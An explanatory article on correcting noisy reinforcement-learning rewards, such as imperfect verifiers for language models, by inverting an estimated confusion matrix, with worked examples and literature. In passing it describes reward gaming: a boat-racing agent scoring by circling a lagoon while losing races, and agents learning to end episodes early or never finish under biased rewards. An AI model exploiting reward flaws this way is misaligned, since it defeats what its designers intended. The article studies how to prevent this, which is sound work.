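# Correcting noisy rewards in reinforcement learning by inverting an estimated confusion matrix

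## What is a reward confusion matrix, and what problem is it meant to solve?

A reward confusion matrix is a table of error probabilities for the feedback that a learning agent receives. Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which an agent improves by trial and error, using a numerical reward as feedback. The reward comes from a fallible source, such as a sensor, a human rater, or a program that checks answers, so the observed reward may differ from the true reward that the designer intended. Someone who knows how often each kind of error occurs can put those frequencies in a matrix and invert it to compute substitute rewards whose average equals the true reward.

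*Reinforcement Learning with Perturbed Rewards* (Wang, Liu and Li, 2020) introduced the technique for video games and simulated control tasks. Since 2025, researchers have also used it to train language models, where the reward often comes from a verifier, a program or model that marks an answer as correct or incorrect. Verifiers sometimes reject correct answers and accept incorrect ones. A string-matching verifier may reject "0.5" because the answer key has "1/2", and a language model acting as verifier may accept nonsense. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of such errors, cites language models that approved a response consisting of a single colon.

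### Learning from rewards

A reinforcement-learning agent is in some state (a board position, a maths question), picks an action, receives a reward and lands in a new state. Its rule for picking actions is called its policy. The agent aims to maximise its total reward over time, usually with later rewards discounted. A reward k steps away is multiplied by γ^k, where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. In an example from Murphy's *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) with γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 counts as 0.86 if it arrives after 15 steps and 0.84 if it arrives after 17, so the agent has a slight incentive to reach it sooner.

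One family of methods learns values. Q-learning, the standard example, keeps a running estimate Q(s, a) of the long-run discounted reward from taking action a in state s and acting well afterwards. After each step the agent has a reward r and a new state s′, and it moves the old estimate a fraction α of the way towards a fresh one:

Q(s, a) ← (1 − α) Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ max over b of Q(s′, b) ]

The bracket adds the reward just received to the discounted value of the best action b available next. Each reward changes the estimate slightly, and if α shrinks at a suitable rate, the estimate converges to a long-run average.

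Policy-gradient methods adjust the policy directly. The agent samples an action, and the update shifts the policy's parameters in the direction that makes that action more likely, by an amount proportional to the reward. For a language model, the prompt is the state, the whole response is the action, and the verifier supplies a reward of 0 or 1. Most versions first subtract an average from the reward, so better-than-average responses become more likely and worse-than-average ones less likely, as *Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) explains.

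Both families rely on averages over many samples, so their performance depends heavily on whether the errors in the reward average out to zero.

### Noise that averages out and noise that does not

Suppose a sensor reads a true reward of 1 as 1.3 half the time and as 0.7 the other half. This noise has zero mean. Each reading is off by 0.3, but the average of a hundred readings will usually be within a few hundredths of 1, so the noise only slows the agent's learning.

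Older work on noisy rewards mostly dealt with this case. In *Reward Estimation for Variance Reduction in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Romoff, Henderson and colleagues (2018) added zero-centred Gaussian noise to the rewards of four simulated robot tasks and trained the agent on a learned prediction of the reward instead of the raw sample. In the simplest setting, the prediction is the mean of N past observations, which has 1/N of the variance of one observation. Training on the prediction beat the better of two baselines by an average of 29% across the four tasks at the lightest noise and 176% at the heaviest, but did about 8% worse with no noise.

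A verifier that rejects 20% of correct answers and accepts 10% of wrong ones produces biased rewards. A correct answer has a true reward of 1 but an average observed reward of 0.8, and a wrong answer has a true reward of 0 but an average observed reward of 0.1. Collecting more data only makes the agent's estimates converge on these wrong averages. Romoff and colleagues used averaging successfully against Gaussian noise, but Wang and colleagues also object that their method reduces variance without reducing bias.

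The bias also depends on how often the agent answers correctly. If the agent gets half of its questions right, this verifier reports a success rate of 45%. It reports 73% when the true accuracy is 90%, and 17% when the true accuracy is 10%. At a true accuracy of one third, the two kinds of error cancel and the reported rate is right, although the verifier still misjudges individual answers at the same rates.

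Errors accumulate in tasks with many steps. With γ = 0.99, a task that gives a true reward of 1 at every step forever has a long-run value of 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100, but an agent that sees those rewards through the verifier's error rates estimates it at 80. A task that never gives a reward has a true value of 0, but the agent estimates it at 10. The agent still ranks the two tasks correctly in this case, but both estimates are wrong.

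### The matrix and its determinant

The verifier's behaviour fits in a small table. Rows stand for the true reward and columns for the observed reward.

| | Observed 0 | Observed 1 |
|---|---|---|
| True 0 (wrong answer) | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| True 1 (correct answer) | 0.2 | 0.8 |

This table is the reward confusion matrix, C. The entry in row i and column j is the probability that true reward level i appears as level j. Each row sums to 1 because every true reward must appear as one of the levels. With rewards of 0 and 1, two error rates determine the whole matrix. The false-positive rate ρ0 is the probability that a true 0 appears as 1, here 0.1, and the false-negative rate ρ1 is the probability that a true 1 appears as 0, here 0.2. The top row is therefore (1 − ρ0, ρ0) and the bottom row is (ρ1, 1 − ρ1).

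The determinant of this matrix is (1 − ρ0)(1 − ρ1) − ρ0ρ1, which simplifies to

J = 1 − ρ0 − ρ1

In the example, the determinant J is 0.72 − 0.02 = 0.7. It also equals the share of correct answers the verifier accepts minus the share of wrong answers it accepts, 0.8 − 0.1, a difference known as Youden's index. J measures discrimination, meaning how well the observed reward separates right answers from wrong ones. It is 1 for a perfect verifier and 0 for one that accepts 30% of correct answers and 30% of wrong ones, because that verifier's verdict carries no information. J is negative when a verifier accepts wrong answers at a higher rate than correct ones.

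Measured error rates show that the example is realistic. On MATH-500, a set of competition-style maths problems, Gupta and Joshi report a rule-based verifier with 10.4% false negatives and no false positives, so J is about 0.90. A language-model verifier on the same problems had 33.6% false positives and 16.2% false negatives, for a J of about 0.50. They also list a reward model that accepted 2.0% of wrong answers and rejected 39.2% of correct ones, for a J of about 0.59. The last two have similar values of J, but the language-model verifier has a higher rate of false positives than false negatives, while the reverse is true of the reward model. This is one reason to keep the whole matrix and not just its determinant.

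The matrix is filled in with row probabilities such as ρ1, the share of correct responses that the verifier rejects. It is easy to confuse ρ1 with the share of rejections that are mistaken, which depends on how good the model is as well as on the verifier. Gupta and Joshi cite an audit of 226,000 responses that a rule-based verifier had rejected, of which 38.5% were correct. That figure is the share of rejections that were mistaken, so it can't be used as ρ1. The example verifier has ρ1 = 0.2 throughout, yet 18% of its rejections are mistaken when the model is right half the time, and 47% when the model is right 80% of the time.

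The matrix can have more than two reward levels. With M possible rewards, it has M rows and M columns, and M(M − 1) of its entries are free to vary. For continuous rewards, Wang and colleagues divide the range into intervals and treat each interval as a level. Using more intervals reduces rounding error but increases the number of probabilities to estimate.

The table relies on a strong assumption called class-conditional noise, which means that the error probabilities depend only on the true reward level. A correct answer must have the same 20% chance of rejection whether the question is easy or hard and whether the answer is tidy or badly formatted. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, state this assumption explicitly. They also assume that, given the true reward, the verifier's error is independent of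 the randomness in sampling the model's response. They acknowledge that real verifiers violate class-conditional noise, since certain stock phrases make a language-model verifier more likely to accept a wrong answer, so they treat ρ0 and ρ1 as effective average rates. El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues (2025), in *Noise-corrected GRPO*, loosen the assumption slightly in their theory by letting the two rates differ between prompts.

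### From noisy labels to noisy rewards

The idea comes from classification, where a program learns from examples whose labels are sometimes wrong. In 1988 Angluin and Laird proposed a model in which every label flips with the same probability, below one half. In *Learning with Noisy Labels*, Natarajan, Dhillon and colleagues (2013) let the flip probability depend on the class, so that positives could turn into negatives more often than the reverse, and assumed that the learner knows both rates.

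Reward correction derives directly from one of Natarajan and colleagues' two methods. A classifier learns by minimising a loss, a number that measures how badly a prediction fits a label. They replaced the loss with a weighted mixture of two losses, one for the observed label and one for the opposite label, with weights that depend on the flip rates. They chose the weights so that the mixture, averaged over the random label flips, equals the loss on the clean label. The method therefore works without identifying which labels are wrong. Their other method weights errors in the two classes differently. On an artificial dataset, their methods stayed above 88% accuracy with 40% of the labels corrupted.

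Wang and colleagues applied this approach to rewards in a paper released as a preprint in 2018 and published in the AAAI conference proceedings in April 2020. They corrected the reward itself instead of the loss, and called the result a surrogate reward. They describe their result for two reward levels as a replication of the one by Natarajan and colleagues. They also extended the method to many levels and added a way to estimate the matrix from the rewards the agent collects, for tasks in which the true reward of each state and action is fixed. An error in the reward can grow in reinforcement learning because the agent builds its estimates on earlier estimates, whereas a classifier works through a given set of examples.

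Cai and colleagues brought the same correction to language models and verifiers, with credit to both earlier papers, and El Mansouri and colleagues likewise adapted the label-noise results to the algorithms in common use there. The notation did not travel as well as the idea:

| Work | False-positive rate (ρ0) | False-negative rate (ρ1) |
|---|---|---|
| Natarajan and colleagues | ρ−1 | ρ+1 |
| Wang and colleagues | e− | e+ |
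| Cai and colleagues | ρ0 | ρ1 |
| El Mansouri and colleagues | ρ+ | ρ− |
| Rad and colleagues | δFP | δFN |
| Gupta and Joshi | ρ+ | ρ− |

The papers use plus and minus signs differently. In the two older papers, the sign gives the true value, so e+ is the rate of false negatives. In El Mansouri and colleagues, and in Gupta and Joshi, it gives the observed value, so ρ+ is the rate of false positives. A reader who applies one convention to the other's formulas will swap the two error rates, and checking J won't reveal the mistake because the swap doesn't change it.

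### Why some assumption about the errors is unavoidable

Before anyone had corrected rewards in this way, Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017) proved in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* that the problem has no solution in its most general form. In their model, each state has its own corruption function, which turns the true reward there into an observed one. They measured an agent by its regret, which is how much less true reward it gets than an agent that knows exactly which world it is in. They showed that if every reward function and every corruption function is possible, any policy's worst-case regret is at least half that of the worst policy.

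The proof pairs each world with a mirror image. For example, a household robot might observe a reward of 1 whenever it stands in the shower and 0 whenever it bakes cakes. In one world these observations are accurate. In the mirror world cakes are worth 1 and the shower 0, but the corruption swaps the two values. The robot's observations are the same in both worlds, so it cannot infer which one it is in and must behave the same way in both. If it spends k of its 100 steps in the shower and the rest baking, it earns k in the first world and 100 − k in the second. The best policy for either world earns 100, so in at least one of them the robot falls at least 50 short, which is half the worst policy's shortfall of 100.

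An agent that knows the confusion matrix can rule out the mirror world, in which right and wrong are exchanged. That world produces the same observations as the example verifier only if the two rows of the matrix are also exchanged, which gives ρ0 = 0.8, ρ1 = 0.9 and J = −0.7. Since the agent knows this is not the verifier's matrix, it can conclude that the true reward is 1 where the observed rewards average 0.8, and 0 where they average 0.1.

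Wang and colleagues say their results do not contradict the theorem because they consider randomly generated noise. This is true, but randomness alone is not enough. If the noise had its own arbitrary rates in every state, the agent would be no better off. The agent also needs one matrix to apply to all states, and some knowledge of what is in it. Even with a single fixed matrix, an agent that has no idea whether J is positive or negative cannot rule out the mirror world, in which the true rewards are swapped. Natarajan and colleagues and Cai and colleagues both build this knowledge into their definitions by requiring the two error rates to sum to less than 1, which makes J positive.

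Everitt and colleagues instead based their own positive results on the assumptions that some states are free of corruption and that only a limited number of the others are corrupt. These assumptions restrict where errors occur but not how large they are. The paper's motivating examples call for this kind of assumption. In one, an agent in a boat-racing game earned a high observed reward by circling a small lagoon and hitting the same targets repeatedly, while losing every race. The corruption is confined to the lagoon, so a single pair of error rates applied equally to every state cannot describe it.

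## How does inverting the matrix give an unbiased reward?

Inverting the matrix produces one number, called the surrogate reward, for each reward the agent can observe. During training, the agent receives the surrogate reward in place of the observed one. The designer computes the surrogate rewards from the error rates alone.

### Two reward levels

Take true rewards of 0 and 1, and let a be the surrogate for an observed 0 and b the surrogate for an observed 1. A wrong answer earns a with probability 1 − ρ0 and b with probability ρ0, and these should average 0. A correct answer earns a with probability ρ1 and b with probability 1 − ρ1, and these should average 1:

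(1 − ρ0) a + ρ0 b = 0

ρ1 a + (1 − ρ1) b = 1

Subtracting the first equation from the second gives J(b − a) = 1, so the two surrogates lie 1/J apart. The first equation can also be written as a + ρ0(b − a) = 0, which gives a = −ρ0/J and then b = (1 − ρ0)/J. One formula covers both cases:

surrogate = (observed − ρ0) / J

For the verifier with ρ0 = 0.1 and ρ1 = 0.2, J is 0.7. A rejected answer earns −0.1/0.7, about −0.14, and an accepted one earns 0.9/0.7, about 1.29. Wrong answers then average 0.9 × (−0.1/0.7) + 0.1 × (0.9/0.7) = 0, and correct answers average 0.2 × (−0.1/0.7) + 0.8 × (0.9/0.7) = 1.

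The surrogate reward is unbiased because its average over the verifier's errors equals the true reward, for correct answers and for wrong answers separately. Each individual surrogate is still wrong, since the true reward is 0 or 1 and the surrogate never takes either value.

Cai and colleagues derive the same formula in a different way. They show that when the true reward is r, the observed reward averages J × r + ρ0. The errors shrink the gap between the average rewards for right and wrong answers from 1 to J, and they raise the average reward for wrong answers from 0 to ρ0. Subtracting ρ0 and dividing by J reverses both effects. The same correction turns the success rates that this verifier reports, 45%, 73% and 17%, into the true accuracies of 50%, 90% and 10%.

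The derivation doesn't use the agent's accuracy, so the same two surrogates remain valid as the agent improves. A more obvious method is to reward each answer with the probability that it is correct given the verdict, but the designer would have to recompute the two rewards whenever the agent's accuracy changed. When the agent is right half the time, the reward would be 0.89 for an accepted answer and 0.18 for a rejected one. These are sensible estimates for individual answers, but correct answers would average only 0.75 and wrong ones 0.25.

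Lemma 1 of Wang and colleagues gives the result for any two reward levels. If the lower level is L and the higher one is H, the surrogates are

observed L: [(1 − ρ1) L − ρ0 H] / J

observed H: [(1 − ρ0) H − ρ1 L] / J

Their proof substitutes these values into the two averages and shows that the results are L and H. With rewards of −1 and 1 and the same error rates as before, the surrogates are about −1.29 and 1.57.

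### Why the surrogates leave the original range

The values −0.14 and 1.29 lie outside the range from 0 to 1, and no pair of values inside it would work. The verifier accepts some wrong answers, which then receive the positive reward b, so a must be negative for wrong answers to average 0. The verifier also rejects some correct answers, which then receive a, so b must be greater than 1 for correct answers to average 1.

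The inverse matrix also has entries below 0 and above 1: for this verifier, its rows are (1.14, −0.14) and (−0.29, 1.29). Each row sums to 1, as in C, but the negative entries can't be probabilities. Van Rooyen and Williamson observed in *Learning in the Presence of Corruption* (2015) that transformations that undo noise generally can't be written as tables of probabilities. A designer therefore can't remove the verifier's bias by randomly flipping some of its verdicts back.

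Clipping the corrected rewards to the original range undoes the correction entirely when the rewards are 0 and 1 and J is positive. The −0.14 becomes 0 and the 1.29 becomes 1, which are the observed rewards again, with their biased averages of 0.1 and 0.8. Clipping only the negative value leaves averages of about 0.13 and 1.03. Wang and colleagues clip the rewards in their Atari games to −1, 0 and 1, but this is harmless if it happens before the correction, because it then only defines the reward levels.

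Many policy-gradient algorithms also clip the size of each policy update, which is a different operation. El Mansouri and colleagues tested whether this clipping alone could handle noisy rewards and found that it stabilized training but did not remove the bias.

### More than two levels

With M reward levels R₀, R₁ and so on, there is one equation for each true level. If the true level is Rᵢ, the agent observes level j with probability cᵢⱼ and receives the surrogate xⱼ. The average has to equal Rᵢ:

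cᵢ₀ x₀ + cᵢ₁ x₁ + … = Rᵢ

Stacking the M equations gives C x = R, where x is the list of surrogates and R the list of true rewards. Multiplying both sides by the inverse of C gives

x = C⁻¹ R

This is Lemma 2 of Wang and colleagues. It holds because the average surrogates are C x = C C⁻¹ R = R. If a state and action can lead to several true rewards, the overall average is also right, because the average for each reward is right.

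Patrini, Rozza and colleagues (2016) had already given the same one-line proof for classification in *Making Deep Neural Networks Robust to Label Noise*. They applied the inverse matrix to a neural network's losses and named the method backward correction because it goes one step back through the noise process.

Suppose the rewards are 0, 1 and 2. A sensor reads 0 and 1 correctly but reads a true 2 as 0 with probability 0.6.

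| | Observed 0 | Observed 1 | Observed 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| True 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| True 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| True 2 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.4 |

The first two rows give x₀ = 0 and x₁ = 1. The third row requires 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × x₂ = 2, so x₂ = 5. Without the correction, a true reward of 2 has an average observed reward of only 0.8, which is less than the observed reward for a true 1.

An observed 2 can only come from a true 2, yet the agent receives a surrogate reward of 5. The extra 3 makes up for the times when a true 2 is misread as 0. A true 2 is read correctly 40% of the time, so the extra 3 adds 1.2 on average. The other 60% of the time, the misreading loses 2, which takes away 1.2 on average and cancels the gain.

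### When the inverse exists

A square matrix C is invertible if the equations C x = R have exactly one solution for every list of rewards R. This holds exactly when the determinant is not zero. With two reward levels, the determinant is J, so C is invertible unless J = 0.

The uninformative verifier that accepts 30% of answers, right or wrong, has (0.7, 0.3) for both rows of its matrix. The equations would require 0.7a + 0.3b to equal both 0 and 1, so no surrogate rewards a and b can satisfy them. In larger matrices, any two true levels with identical rows cause the same failure, even if the sensor reads every other level perfectly.

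A matrix can also lack an inverse when all its rows differ. Suppose a sensor reads the lowest and highest of three reward levels correctly, but reads the middle one as the lowest half the time and as the highest the other half. The middle row is then the average of the other two, so the matrix has no inverse. An invertible matrix guarantees that the equations for the surrogate rewards have a solution whatever the true rewards are, but without an inverse they can still have one for some rewards. If the rewards are 0, 1 and 2, surrogates of 0 and 2 for the two readings work because 1 is halfway between 0 and 2. If the top reward is 5 instead, the middle level averages 2.5 when it should average 1, so the equations have no solution.

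The number of observed levels can also differ from the number of true levels. Van Rooyen and Williamson handle this with a pseudo-inverse, which generalises the inverse to non-square matrices. For example, a verifier might reject, abstain or accept, with probabilities 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 for wrong answers and 0.1, 0.2 and 0.7 for correct ones. Unbiasedness gives two equations for the three surrogate rewards, so many sets of surrogates satisfy it. The pseudo-inverse gives the set with the smallest sum of squares, here about −0.28, 0.28 and 1.39. With fewer observed levels than true ones, no general correction exists.

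In practice, the determinant is rarely exactly zero. It is more often close to zero, which makes the surrogates and their variance very large. Patrini and colleagues suggest mixing C with the identity matrix, the matrix of a perfect signal, before inverting it. This makes the surrogates smaller but brings back some bias. An equal mixture halves the example verifier's assumed error rates to 0.05 and 0.1, and the surrogates then average 0.88 for correct answers and 0.06 for wrong ones.

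The formula still works when J is negative, provided the designer knows the matrix. For example, the mirror-image verifier has ρ0 = 0.8 and ρ1 = 0.9, so J = −0.7. The formula gives a surrogate reward of about 1.14 for a rejected answer and −0.29 for an accepted one. Wrong answers average 0.2 × 1.143 + 0.8 × (−0.286) = 0, and correct ones average 0.9 × 1.143 + 0.1 × (−0.286) = 1. This verifier is as informative as the original one, and the formula in effect reverses its verdicts.

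Wang and colleagues require only that the matrix be invertible. Their noisiest symmetric setting flips a two-level reward 90% of the time, so J is −0.8. They also prove that the magnitude of any surrogate is at most M × R_max / det(C), where R_max is the largest true reward. The printed bound needs an absolute value around det(C) to cover negative determinants.

Cai and colleagues assume that J is positive, and their code also keeps the estimated J above a small positive constant. This is sensible when the rates are only estimates. If the true J were 0.05 and the estimate were −0.05, the correction would reward wrong answers more than correct ones.

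### Continuous rewards

Wang and colleagues split a continuous reward, such as a robot's speed, into intervals and give each interval the value of its midpoint. The surrogate rewards are then unbiased for the rounded reward, which differs from the exact reward by at most half an interval's width.

In Wang and colleagues' Pendulum task, where the agent keeps a pendulum upright, rewards run from about −16.3 to 0. They divide this range into 17 intervals of width 1 and value each at its highest point rather than its midpoint, so the rounding overstates a reward by up to 1. The matrix has 17 × 16 = 272 entries to estimate. Halving the width would halve the rounding error but raise the number of entries to 34 × 33 = 1,122, with fewer observations for each. They leave this trade-off to be settled by experiment.

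In *The Distributional Reward Critic Framework for Reinforcement Learning Under Perturbed Rewards*, Chen, Zhu and Perrault (2024) use a version of the matrix that keeps the reward continuous. The noise moves a reward up or down by a whole number of intervals and preserves its position within the interval. With intervals of width 2, a reward of 3.1 might become 7.1. They prove that this noise model can approximate any noise that stays within the reward range, with an error of at most one interval width.

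Instead of inverting the matrix, they train a neural network to predict the most likely reward interval from the state, the action and the next state, and then shift the observed reward back into that interval. The network's intervals have to line up with those of the noise. If the noise shifts rewards by multiples of 2 and the network can only shift them back by multiples of 3, some error remains however much data there is. In a simulation whose noise had 5 intervals, this error disappeared when the network used 5, 10, 15 or 20 intervals. Using more intervals than necessary makes the network more likely to overfit when data are limited.

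How well the reward intervals align with changes in the noise also matters for the inverse matrix. If a sensor becomes unreliable above a reward of 2.5, an interval from 2 to 3 mixes reliable and unreliable readings, so no single row of C describes both.

Chen and colleagues also object that the surrogate depends only on the observed reward. It therefore makes no use of the fact that similar states and actions often have similar rewards. This is a fair objection to how noisy the surrogates are, but they are still unbiased.

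### A separate matrix for each state

Error rates may differ between states. For example, a verifier may make fewer errors on easy questions than on hard ones. Wang and colleagues propose using a separate confusion matrix for each state in this situation. The agent uses the surrogate rewards computed from its current state's matrix, which are unbiased if that matrix is invertible.

Suppose the example verifier keeps its usual rates on easy questions but rejects half of the correct answers to hard ones. For hard questions, ρ1 is 0.5 and J is 0.4, so the surrogate rewards are −0.25 and 2.25. Using one matrix for both kinds of question, with the average ρ1 of 0.35, would give a J of 0.55. Correct answers would then receive an average reward of 1.27 on easy questions and 0.73 on hard ones, instead of 1 on both. Wrong answers would still average 0, because ρ0 is the same for both kinds of question.

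Allowing the noise rates to vary by state or prompt means estimating many more probabilities. Wang and colleagues divide Pendulum's states into 16,000 cells to estimate a single shared matrix. A separate 17-level matrix for each cell would have more than 4 million free entries. El Mansouri and colleagues' theory allows different rates for each prompt, but in their experiments they estimate a single pair of rates and apply it to every prompt.

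Separate matrices also don't help with errors that depend on what the agent does within a state. In language-model training the state is the prompt, so a matrix for each prompt can account for hard questions. But each matrix still applies the same error rate to every wrong answer to a question, even if the verifier tends to accept those that contain a certain phrase.

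## When does the correction change what the agent learns?

Correcting the rewards changes the values the agent receives, but it may not change which policy is best. With two reward levels, the errors only shift the average rewards and rescale them by J, which is one minus the sum of the two error rates. If J is positive and every episode has the same length, the policy that earns the most observed reward also earns the most true reward. An uncorrected agent with enough data should then learn the same behaviour as a corrected one.

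The correction can change the best policy in five situations:

- Episodes can end at different times.
- There are three or more reward levels, with uneven errors.
- J is negative.
- The designer adds other terms to the reward.
- The error rates differ between states or prompts.

### A shift and a rescaling

With rewards of 0 and 1, a true reward of r has an average observed reward of ρ0 + J × r. For any two levels, a lower one L and a higher one H, the same algebra gives

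average observed reward = b + J × r, where b = ρ1 L + ρ0 H

The shift b equals ρ0 when the reward levels are 0 and 1. With two levels, errors can only scale and shift the average rewards, because a straight line passes through any two points.

Now suppose an episode lasts n steps and a policy earns a discounted total of V in true rewards. Its observed rewards have an average total of

J × V + b × (1 + γ + γ² + … + γ^(n−1))

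The second term depends only on n, so if n is the same for every policy, it adds the same constant to every policy's total. Multiplying by a positive J keeps the totals in the same order, so the policy with the highest true total also has the highest observed total. The same holds for tasks that never end, where the bracket sums to 1/(1 − γ). For the example verifier with γ = 0.99, the constant is 0.1 × 100 = 10.

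In *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022) make the same argument for adding a constant to undiscounted rewards. Their argument requires all trajectories from a given state to have the same length.

A language model that answers each question once receives one reward per response, so its episodes have a single step. Rad and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter model on Python problems with some test results artificially flipped and no correction. Before training, the model solved about 12.8% of the validation problems at the first attempt. After two passes through the training data, it solved 20.8% with clean rewards, 18.6% at J = 0.7, and 14.6% or 16.0% at J = 0.3, depending on the mix of errors. Rad and colleagues argue that noise with a positive J changes only the speed of learning, but 1,410 updates were too few to show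 whether the noisy runs would eventually catch up.

In such cases the correction mainly restores the scale of the rewards. Dividing by J = 0.7 makes the average policy-gradient update 43% larger, which a higher learning rate would also do.

### Episodes of different lengths

If the agent's actions affect when an episode ends, the shift b adds up over more steps for some policies than for others. This can reverse the agent's goal even when J is positive.

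In CartPole, the agent moves a cart to keep a pole upright. It earns +1 for every step, and the episode ends when the pole or cart strays too far, or at a 200-step limit. Wang and colleagues added noise by changing some of these rewards to −1. If 70% of them change, the average observed reward is

0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × (−1) = −0.4

By this report's own calculation from this set-up, without discounting, balancing the pole for 200 steps gives an average total observed reward of −80, while dropping it after 10 steps gives −4. An agent trained without the correction therefore gets more observed reward by dropping the pole as early as possible. The noise reverses which outcome scores higher even though J is positive (ρ0 is 0 and ρ1 is 0.7, so J is 0.3).

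The surrogate reward is (1 + 0.7)/0.3, or about 5.67, when the agent observes +1, and −1 when it observes −1. The average is 0.3 × 5.67 − 0.7 = 1, so balancing the pole is again the best policy.

The shift alone causes the problem. In this example b is −0.7, and subtracting it from every observed reward raises the average from −0.4 to 0.3, which is enough to make balancing worthwhile. Dividing by J then brings the average back to 1. With fewer errors, the shift is too small to matter. The average observed reward is 0.8 if 10% of the rewards change and 0.4 if 30% do, so balancing is the best policy even without a correction.

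Reducing the variance does not help. The reward predictor of Romoff and colleagues learns the average observed reward, so in this case it would learn −0.4.

False positives can cause the opposite problem, in which the agent avoids finishing. Suppose an agent in a maze earns 0 at every step and 1 for reaching the exit, which ends the episode. With the example verifier's error rates and γ = 0.99, leaving at once earns 0.8 on average, while wandering forever earns 0.1/(1 − 0.99) = 10, so the best policy for the observed rewards is never to leave. Even with a false-positive rate of 1%, wandering would earn 1, which is still more than leaving earns.

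Work on learned reward functions has documented both problems. Knox and colleagues describe a grid world that gives −1 per step until the agent reaches a goal. Raising the reward to +1 per step makes avoiding the goal optimal. *DERAIL* (2020), a set of diagnostic tasks, includes a three-state environment where the agent can end the episode early or continue until time runs out. The best choice depends only on whether every reward is +1 or −1.

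Agents respond to these incentives in practice. *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* (2020) reports experiments with GAIL, a method that learns a reward from expert demonstrations. When the learned rewards were always positive, the agents failed every task and their episodes always ran to the time limit. When the rewards were always negative, episodes in the GoToDoor task were shorter than with neutral rewards, but the agents succeeded less often.

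One remedy is to make all episodes equally long. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) proposes doing this for learned rewards by adding endless steps with a reward of 0 after an episode ends. For noisy rewards, this works only if the added steps have the same shift as the real ones. In CartPole, if balancing earns −0.4 per step, the agent would do better to keep balancing when each added step is worth −0.7, but better to drop the pole when each is worth 0.

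### Three or more reward levels

With three or more reward levels, the average observed reward need not be a linear function of the true reward, so errors can change the order of the averages. In the earlier example with rewards of 0, 1 and 2, the sensor reads a true 2 as 0 so often that the best outcome has a lower average observed reward than the middle one. An agent that learns from the uncorrected rewards and can choose between these two outcomes picks the middle one, however much data it collects.

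The correction can matter even when noise keeps the average rewards in the right order, because the gaps between them affect choices when outcomes are uncertain. Suppose the sensor misreads a true 2 as 0 40% of the time, so that it averages 1.2, and reads 0 and 1 correctly. An agent can take a sure reward of 1, or a gamble that pays 2 with probability 0.7 and 0 otherwise. The gamble has a true average of 1.4 but an observed average of 0.7 × 1.2 = 0.84, so without the correction the agent wrongly turns it down.

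Errors spread evenly over all the other levels do not cause this problem. Suppose there are M levels, and each true reward Rᵢ becomes each of the other levels with probability ω/(M − 1), where ω is the total error rate. If m is the plain average of the M levels, a short original calculation gives

average observed reward = (1 − λ) Rᵢ + λ m, where λ = ωM/(M − 1)

This is a shift and a rescaling for any number of levels. The rescaling factor 1 − λ is positive as long as ω is below (M − 1)/M, which is two thirds for three levels. For example, if a sensor misreads every reward 60% of the time and chooses evenly between the two wrong levels, true rewards of 0, 1 and 2 are read as 0.9, 1 and 1.1 on average, so they keep their order and equal spacing. The sensor in the earlier example makes fewer errors overall, but it misreads only the top level.

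### Which noise changes the optimal policy?

Chen and colleagues classify methods by whether they can handle noise that changes the optimal policy. They give the example of a positive affine transformation as noise that leaves it unchanged. The average observed reward is then ω0 × R + ω1, where R is the true reward and ω0 is above 0. For two reward levels, ω0 is J and ω1 is b. They say that surrogate rewards and their own method can handle both kinds of noise, whereas Romoff and colleagues' reward predictor assumes that the optimal policy is unchanged.

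A positive affine transformation of the reward is guaranteed to preserve the best policy only if all episodes have the same length. The CartPole noise is such a transformation, with ω0 = 0.3 and ω1 = −0.7, yet it reverses the best policy. The same problem could arise in some of Chen and colleagues' experiments with simulated robots. HalfCheetah and Reacher episodes always run to the step limit, but Hopper and Walker2d episodes end early if the robot gets into an unhealthy position, such as upside down. One type of noise in these experiments replaces the reward, with probability ω, by a random value from the whole reward range. The average reward is then (1 − ω) times the true reward plus ω times the midpoint of the range. This can't change the best policy in HalfCheetah or Reacher, but the added constant could change it in Hopper or Walker2d.

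The noise model for continuous rewards can change which of two rewards is higher on average, even when every wrong interval is equally likely. In an invented example, rewards run from 0 to 6 in three intervals of width 2. The noise moves a reward to each wrong interval with probability 0.15, keeping its position within the interval. A reward of 1.9 can become 3.9 or 5.9, so it averages 2.8. A reward of 2.1 can become 0.1 or 4.1, and its average stays at 2.1. On average, the noise shifts the outer intervals towards the middle of the range, raising rewards in the lowest by 0.9 and lowering those in the highest by 0.9. Two rewards on either side of a boundary therefore swap order if they are less than 0.9 apart.

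### Negative J

If J is negative, multiplying the rewards by it reverses the order of the policies. In tasks with equal episode lengths, the policy that looks best is then the one with the lowest true reward. Rad and colleagues tested this with 60% false positives and 50% false negatives, which gives J = −0.1. The share of problems the model solved fell from about 12.8% to 0.16%. At J = 0, the model finished at 13.4%, close to where it started.

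With more than two reward levels, the sign of the determinant no longer shows whether the noise has reversed their order. Wang and colleagues' symmetric noise swaps each level with its mirror image (the lowest with the highest, for example) with probability ω. If the levels are equally spaced, this shifts the expected reward and rescales it by 1 − 2ω. In Pong, where winning a point earns 1 and losing one earns −1, they plot results for ω from 0.6 to 0.9. The rescaling factor then runs from −0.2 to −0.8, so an agent without the correction receives more reward on average for losing a point than for winning one. For the 17 levels in Pendulum, the determinant is (1 − 2ω)⁸. At ω = 0.7 this is positive, but the rescaling factor is −0.4, so the order is reversed.

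### Rewards combined with other terms

The scale of the reward matters when the designer adds a term that the errors do not affect. Suppose a language model can write a long solution that is always correct or a quick guess that is always wrong, and the designer subtracts 0.75 from the reward for the long solution because of its length. The true totals are 0.25 for the solution and 0 for the guess. With the example verifier, the observed averages are 0.8 − 0.75 = 0.05 for the solution and 0.1 for the guess, so a model trained on the uncorrected rewards learns to guess. The errors have reduced the benefit of being right from 1 to 0.7, which is less than the length penalty. This case has two reward levels, a positive J and one-step episodes, so the penalty alone makes the difference.

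A more common added term is a penalty for moving away from a reference model, usually the model as it was before reinforcement learning. The designer maximises the average reward minus β times the KL divergence, a measure of how far the model's distribution of responses has moved from the reference model's. With observed rewards, the objective becomes

ρ0 + J × [ average true reward − (β/J) × KL divergence ]

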